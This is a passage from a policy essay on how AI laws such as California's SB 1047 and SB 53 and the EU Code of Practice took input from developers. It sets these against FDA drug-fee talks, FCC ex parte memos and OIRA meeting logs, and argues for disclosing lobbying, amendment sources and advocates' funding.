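Lawmakers who refused to talk to developers would write worse laws. Open-source developers, for example, pointed out a problem with SB 1047's shutdown duty that its drafters had missed. Developers also know how long engineers need to work out what an escaped model did, and which safety tests give consistent results. The science is only a few years old and changes with each generation of models, so the best source is often someone who has run the tests recently.

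Some of these conversations have to be private. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, concluded in 2014 that private contacts may be "indispensable" when a rule involves sensitive information. A developer is unlikely to explain at a public hearing how an intruder nearly reached its model weights. Publicly funded researchers with enough computing power and access to test frontier models could supply some of the facts in developers' place.

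All this is a good reason to ask developers about facts, but not to let them decide how much danger the public should accept or how large a fine should be. Building models gives them no special authority on those questions.

### Six requests, sorted

One way to separate factual advice from value judgments is to imagine a lawmaker who cares only about safety. If this lawmaker would make the change a company wants after learning what the company knows, the company has given factual advice. If the lawmaker would still refuse, the company is asking to trade safety for something else, such as lower costs or secrecy.

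| Request | Who made it | Kind | What the safety-minded lawmaker would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls | Open-source developers, SB 1047 | Fact | Agree, since nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's computer |
| Drop the duty to determine a model's safety before training it | California Chamber of Commerce, SB 1047 | Fact | Agree, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist |
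| Let outsiders test a model before its developer has finished testing | Anthropic, SB 1047 | Fact | Agree, since the old wording could have delayed useful tests |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Anthropic, SB 1047 | Value | Refuse, and accept incomplete early reports |
| Don't penalise inadequate precautions before harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic, SB 1047 | Value | Refuse |
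| Make outside assessment optional | Model providers, EU Code | Value | Refuse, but excuse a provider that can't find an evaluator |

The reporting deadline is the hardest to classify as advice or rule-writing, because engineers do know how long an incident takes to diagnose. If diagnosis usually takes ten days, a legislature could allow 15 days, or it could require a two-line warning within 72 hours and a full report later. The choice depends on whether the state would accept more errors to get warnings sooner.

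Anthropic's request on penalties also relied on a prediction that a new state office would often demand the wrong precautions. Even if that prediction was right, someone would have had to bear the risk while the office learned. Developers might have paid for useless precautions under the original bill, while other people might have been hurt for lack of useful ones under Anthropic's proposal.

The chairs of the EU Code handled the last request well. They accepted the factual claim that evaluators are scarce, and made an exception for providers that can't find a qualified one, without accepting the request itself.

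The factual claim behind a company's request may be false. A company may exaggerate how long diagnosis takes, for example, and perhaps only a rival or a former employee could contradict it. Lawmakers therefore need to have such claims checked by people who know enough to do so. When a request involves a choice between values, lawmakers need to hear from the people who would be worse off before making a decision.

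### How American drug companies bargain with their regulator

American drug regulation has tried to do both while negotiating directly with the industry. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The fees made up over 70 per cent of the agency's human drugs budget in fiscal year 2025 (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*). Congress must renew the law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate in private over how the agency will use the money, and agree on a commitment letter for Congress.

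Under the U.S. Code section *Reauthorization; reporting requirements*, the FDA must hold a public meeting and take written comments before these talks start. During the talks, it must meet patient and consumer groups at least once a month and publish minutes of each negotiating session within 30 days. Afterwards, it must publish the agreement, take comments for 30 days, hold another public meeting and tell Congress what it changed in response.

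Congress strengthened the rule on meeting minutes in December 2022. Until then, the FDA could wait to publish the minutes until just before it presented its recommendations to Congress. NCHR, a health research group, complained that past minutes had been "too vague to be informative". The minutes must now describe any substantive proposal and significant disagreement "in sufficient detail".

As a result, outsiders can follow some requests through the talks. In February 2026 the FDA proposed lower fees for companies that run their first human trials in the United States. *PDUFA VIII*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported from the minutes that the industry objected that the fee law might not be the right tool. The near-final agreement that FDA officials presented to public groups in April still halved the application fee for such companies (FDA 2026).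 The industry evidently failed to keep the incentive out, though it may have won concessions on the details. There is no public record from which outsiders could trace the September 2025 cuts to SB 53 in this way.

Public groups could speak but got less of what they wanted. Public Citizen's *Comments regarding the beginning of negotiations regarding PDUFA VIII* (2025) asked the FDA to seek support for yearly measures of how far newly approved drugs reduce illness and death. In April 2026, participants still complained that the agreement had no measures of public health. Public Citizen also asked for "full and equal participation" in the negotiations. When other groups raised the same point in November, FDA officials answered that separate meetings followed the statute and legal interpretations of it (FDA, 2025).

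The industry also had much more of the agency's time. The FDA and the industry planned for their steering committee to meet twice a week, according to minutes from FDA (2025), and smaller groups met as well. Patient and consumer groups had seven meetings between November 2025 and May 2026, or about one a month, and the last was half an hour long. *Yale experts urge reforming* (Hayes, 2025) reports that in the previous round the FDA held only six of these meetings in more than a year, despite the rule that they be monthly.

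Ziaks and colleagues examined the minutes of 22 public meetings from the three previous rounds and concluded that the meetings were mainly listening sessions, built around presentations by FDA staff. They partly blamed the lack of public information about the parallel talks with industry. All 22 meetings took place before the new rule on minutes, so we don't yet know whether better minutes help the public groups influence the result.

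The fee programme as a whole has a mixed record. Before it began, the FDA took an average of 29 months to review a new drug. It now takes 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, which helps patients as well as companies. But Mitchell, Trivedi and Bach (2022), in *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*, found that most of the policy changes made through the fee laws had favoured the industry. Those changes include faster approvals, so the public did not necessarily lose each time, but they also include changes to the evidence a drug needs for approval. FDA officials told public groups in 2025 that renewal was about the review process and "not FDA policy", which is hard to reconcile with that history.

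Lawmakers working on AI could also publish minutes of their meetings with companies, but they would need a deadline shorter than 30 days. If Senator Wiener's staff had met a company about SB 53 on 2 September 2025, a 30-day deadline would have let them wait until 2 October to publish the minutes, three days after Governor Newsom signed the law.

Copying the negotiations themselves would be riskier. The FDA has leverage because it can refuse to approve a drug and its own scientists study the trial data. The state AI laws give officials no such veto, so an AI office that negotiated its commitments with developers would depend on the developers for facts and have little to withhold from them.

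### A memo within two days

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, has a faster system. In its "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, anyone may lobby staff in private but must then file a memorandum. The rule's text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires the memo to list everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments, not just the subjects. The FCC's *When are Ex Parte Presentations Allowed?* explains that the memo is generally due within two business days. Under that deadline, a memo about a meeting on 2 September would have been due on 4 September, the day before the last amendments to SB 53.

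The FCC had to close a loophole to make its disclosure rule work. The rule once required lobbyists to describe a meeting only if they had presented something new. When the FCC proposed to change this, it suggested that the exemption left the record too thin and deprived others of a fair chance to respond.

OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft federal regulations, keeps a log of its meetings with outsiders. It discloses the date, who attended and any papers they handed over, according to Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration*. Researchers have used this log to study influence. *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, from the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, reports that 65 per cent of participants represented regulated industries and 12 per cent represented public interest groups. Rules discussed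 at such meetings were 29 per cent more likely to change than other rules.

Haeder and Yackee, in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). More lobbying went with more changes to the text, according to a summary of the research in The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020), and rules were likely to change significantly when only business groups lobbied. Only public interest groups lobbied in just a handful of cases, too few for a fair comparison with business groups. Companies may also request meetings mainly about rules they expect to be able to change, which would produce some of the same pattern even if the meetings had no effect. Cass Sunstein, who used to run OIRA, maintains that the meetings don't influence its decisions.

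If the meetings do influence rules, the log hasn't prevented it. But the log has given researchers a way to test for that influence, which the private talks over SB 53 haven't.

ACUS advises agencies not to restrict private contacts before they publish a proposed rule, because early conversations help them gather facts. After that, it recommends that they disclose every substantive contact. They should take the most care once public comments have closed, when other people may have no chance to reply. In both California and Brussels, the least explained changes to AI rules came at that late stage.

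ACUS and the FCC were dealing with agencies, whose decisions courts can review against a public record. A legislature would have to impose contact disclosure rules on itself. They therefore suit the next stage of AI regulation better than the last. They would fit rulemaking under New York's RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act, and the EU taskforce where signatories discuss how to interpret the Code.

### Naming, sharing and explaining changes

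A legislature could also publish the edits that people request and name who requested them, so readers could compare a company's wording with the next version of the bill. The drug-fee minutes do part of this. They record, for example, that "Industry" proposed revisions to a passage on patients' experiences, but RAPS's account of the minutes gives neither the wording nor the company. Trade associations also review drafts of the minutes, and in November 2025 they asked for more time to do so.

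California's legislature publishes no online record of who changes bills, according to the San Francisco Public Press, and refused to release its direct communications about SB 53. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has advised California lawmakers, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that technology lobbyists, sometimes behind industry groups, arrive at the last minute asking legislators to replace "shall" with "may". A company can ask for that quietly, but would find it awkward to defend if a public record named the company as the source. No one has tested on an AI law whether naming the source would discourage such requests.

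Equal access to drafts would help people who disagree with a company answer it in time. Public groups lacked that access in the drug talks. In November 2025 patient and consumer groups told the FDA that they couldn't say anything useful without knowing what the agency and industry wanted. FDA officials promised to share priorities through the minutes, but said they would keep some details private while the talks continued. Public groups heard an overview of the agreement only in April, when the talks were nearly over. In May they asked officials to publish the proposed changes to the statute as well as the commitment letter (FDA, 2026). The officials said they would consider it, though doing so would depart from past practice.

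The FDA released the letter in August and took comments until 16 October, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a guide by the law firm Akin. The agency may still revise the agreement before sending it to Congress by 15 January 2027. But it had already settled the terms with the industry by August, so any group that wanted a change had to persuade it to reopen the deal. The EU's drafters gave outsiders more chance to shape the Code by letting everyone comment on three drafts, but only providers could attend the separate workshops with the chairs.

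Publishing reasons for late amendments would take even less work. A sponsor could attach a paragraph to each amendment explaining the problem it solves, who raised it and why the earlier wording failed. Similarly, ACUS recommends that when agency officials rely on significant new information they received privately after comments closed, they disclose it and consider reopening the comment period. ACUS admits that reopening can cause long delays. A legislature near the end of its session couldn't wait for another round of comments, but it could publish the reasons before voting.

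A written reason would also show whether the sponsor had mistaken a value judgment for a fact. Other experts can check the claim that "developers cannot tell within 72 hours whether an incident has occurred", but if the reason is that "the penalty was too high", the sponsor still has to explain why.

### Conflicts of interest on both sides

Conflict-of-interest rules are meant to keep people with a stake in a text from helping to write or summarise it. Kroet reports that the European Commission's tender for consultants on the Code of Practice barred conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". That wording left the Commission to judge whether a given tie mattered, and it chose contractors with ties to model providers. A stricter rule would name the disqualifying ties in advance, such as recent income from a company the text will regulate.

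A similar dispute concerns Snabe, the Commission's AI envoy. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* quotes a campaigner who alleges that Snabe owns millions of euros' worth of stock in AI companies. In both cases, outsiders complained only after the Commission had made its choice, when a ruling could do less good.

The drug-fee law shows that public representatives need conflict rules too. In the last completed round, 45 of the 54 attendees whom Ziaks and colleagues checked had ties to the drug industry. *Drug Money*, an investigation by the government watchdog group POGO, found that at least 39 of the 42 groups in the previous round's public meetings had received money from drug companies. One was the National Health Council, whose chief executive praised the resulting agreement at an FDA forum on behalf of patients. The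 council told POGO that 77 per cent of its funding the previous year had come from the drug and biotech industries, but its chief executive denied that it spoke for industry.

He may have been sincere, since patients with a fatal disease have their own reasons to want faster approvals. But officials who think they are hearing an independent view should know who pays for it. The San Francisco Public Press reports that some AI safety organisations receive money directly from AI companies. If a legislature brings advocates into the talks to balance the developers, it should ask the advocates to disclose their funders.

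### Rules that can change later

Lawmakers can take more risks with uncertain advice if they can correct the result. If a 15-day deadline turns out to hide serious incidents, a regulator with the power to revise the deadline could shorten it without a new law. New York gave its AI office some power of this kind, but California didn't. According to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission says it can't itself amend the EU Code.

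The drug-fee law has the strongest revision rule because it expires every five years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this deadline created a regular opportunity to change FDA policy, and that the industry benefits from the urgency because a lapse would interrupt the agency's funding. New York's AI office can also charge developers for its costs, but it doesn't have to negotiate a new agreement with them every five years to keep the money. An AI law would do better to tie revision to evidence, such as a serious incident that nobody had to report, than to a date on which the regulator runs out of funds.

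### Would openness backfire?

Disclosure may move lobbying out of sight. A company that must log its meetings can send a trade association, fund friendly research or talk to a legislator at a dinner. Brookings points to the large number of meetings in the White House log as a sign that lobbying groups still value them, which is some reassurance, but a log doesn't count the conversations held elsewhere. Tracing amendments therefore seems more promising than tracing meetings. A sponsor required to explain where a new clause came from would have to disclose an idea raised over dinner as well as one sent in a letter, though the sponsor could still lie or leave something out.

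Balanced access can also favour advocacy groups with staff over those without. A charity can't use an invitation to every meeting if its only specialist is busy. In May 2026 participants in the drug-fee meetings asked the FDA for short briefings on technical material when it invites public comments, which suggests that even regular attendees struggled with the material. Advocates also disagree with each other. Encode defended the narrower whistleblower protections in SB 53 as a fair balance, while Oakland Privacy, a grassroots group that had supported an early draft, found the final version disappointing. A single seat for "civil society" would probably have gone to the better-connected group.

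The most serious objection is that a sponsor may need secrecy to pass anything. Wiener couldn't easily have offered to give up audits for a governor's support if his allies had read about the offer the next morning. FDA officials make a similar argument about proposals that are still evolving. The Yale researchers whom Hayes quotes accept that openness could delay the drug talks, but note that closed talks have been delayed too.

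A sponsor needs that protection only during negotiations. In the eight days between the last amendments to SB 53 and the final vote, Wiener could have published who had asked for each change and why, without revealing any offer he had rejected. Some companies might have asked for less if they had expected their requests to be published. Those with a factual correction to make would have had less to fear. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, had made its complaint about untrained models in an open letter.
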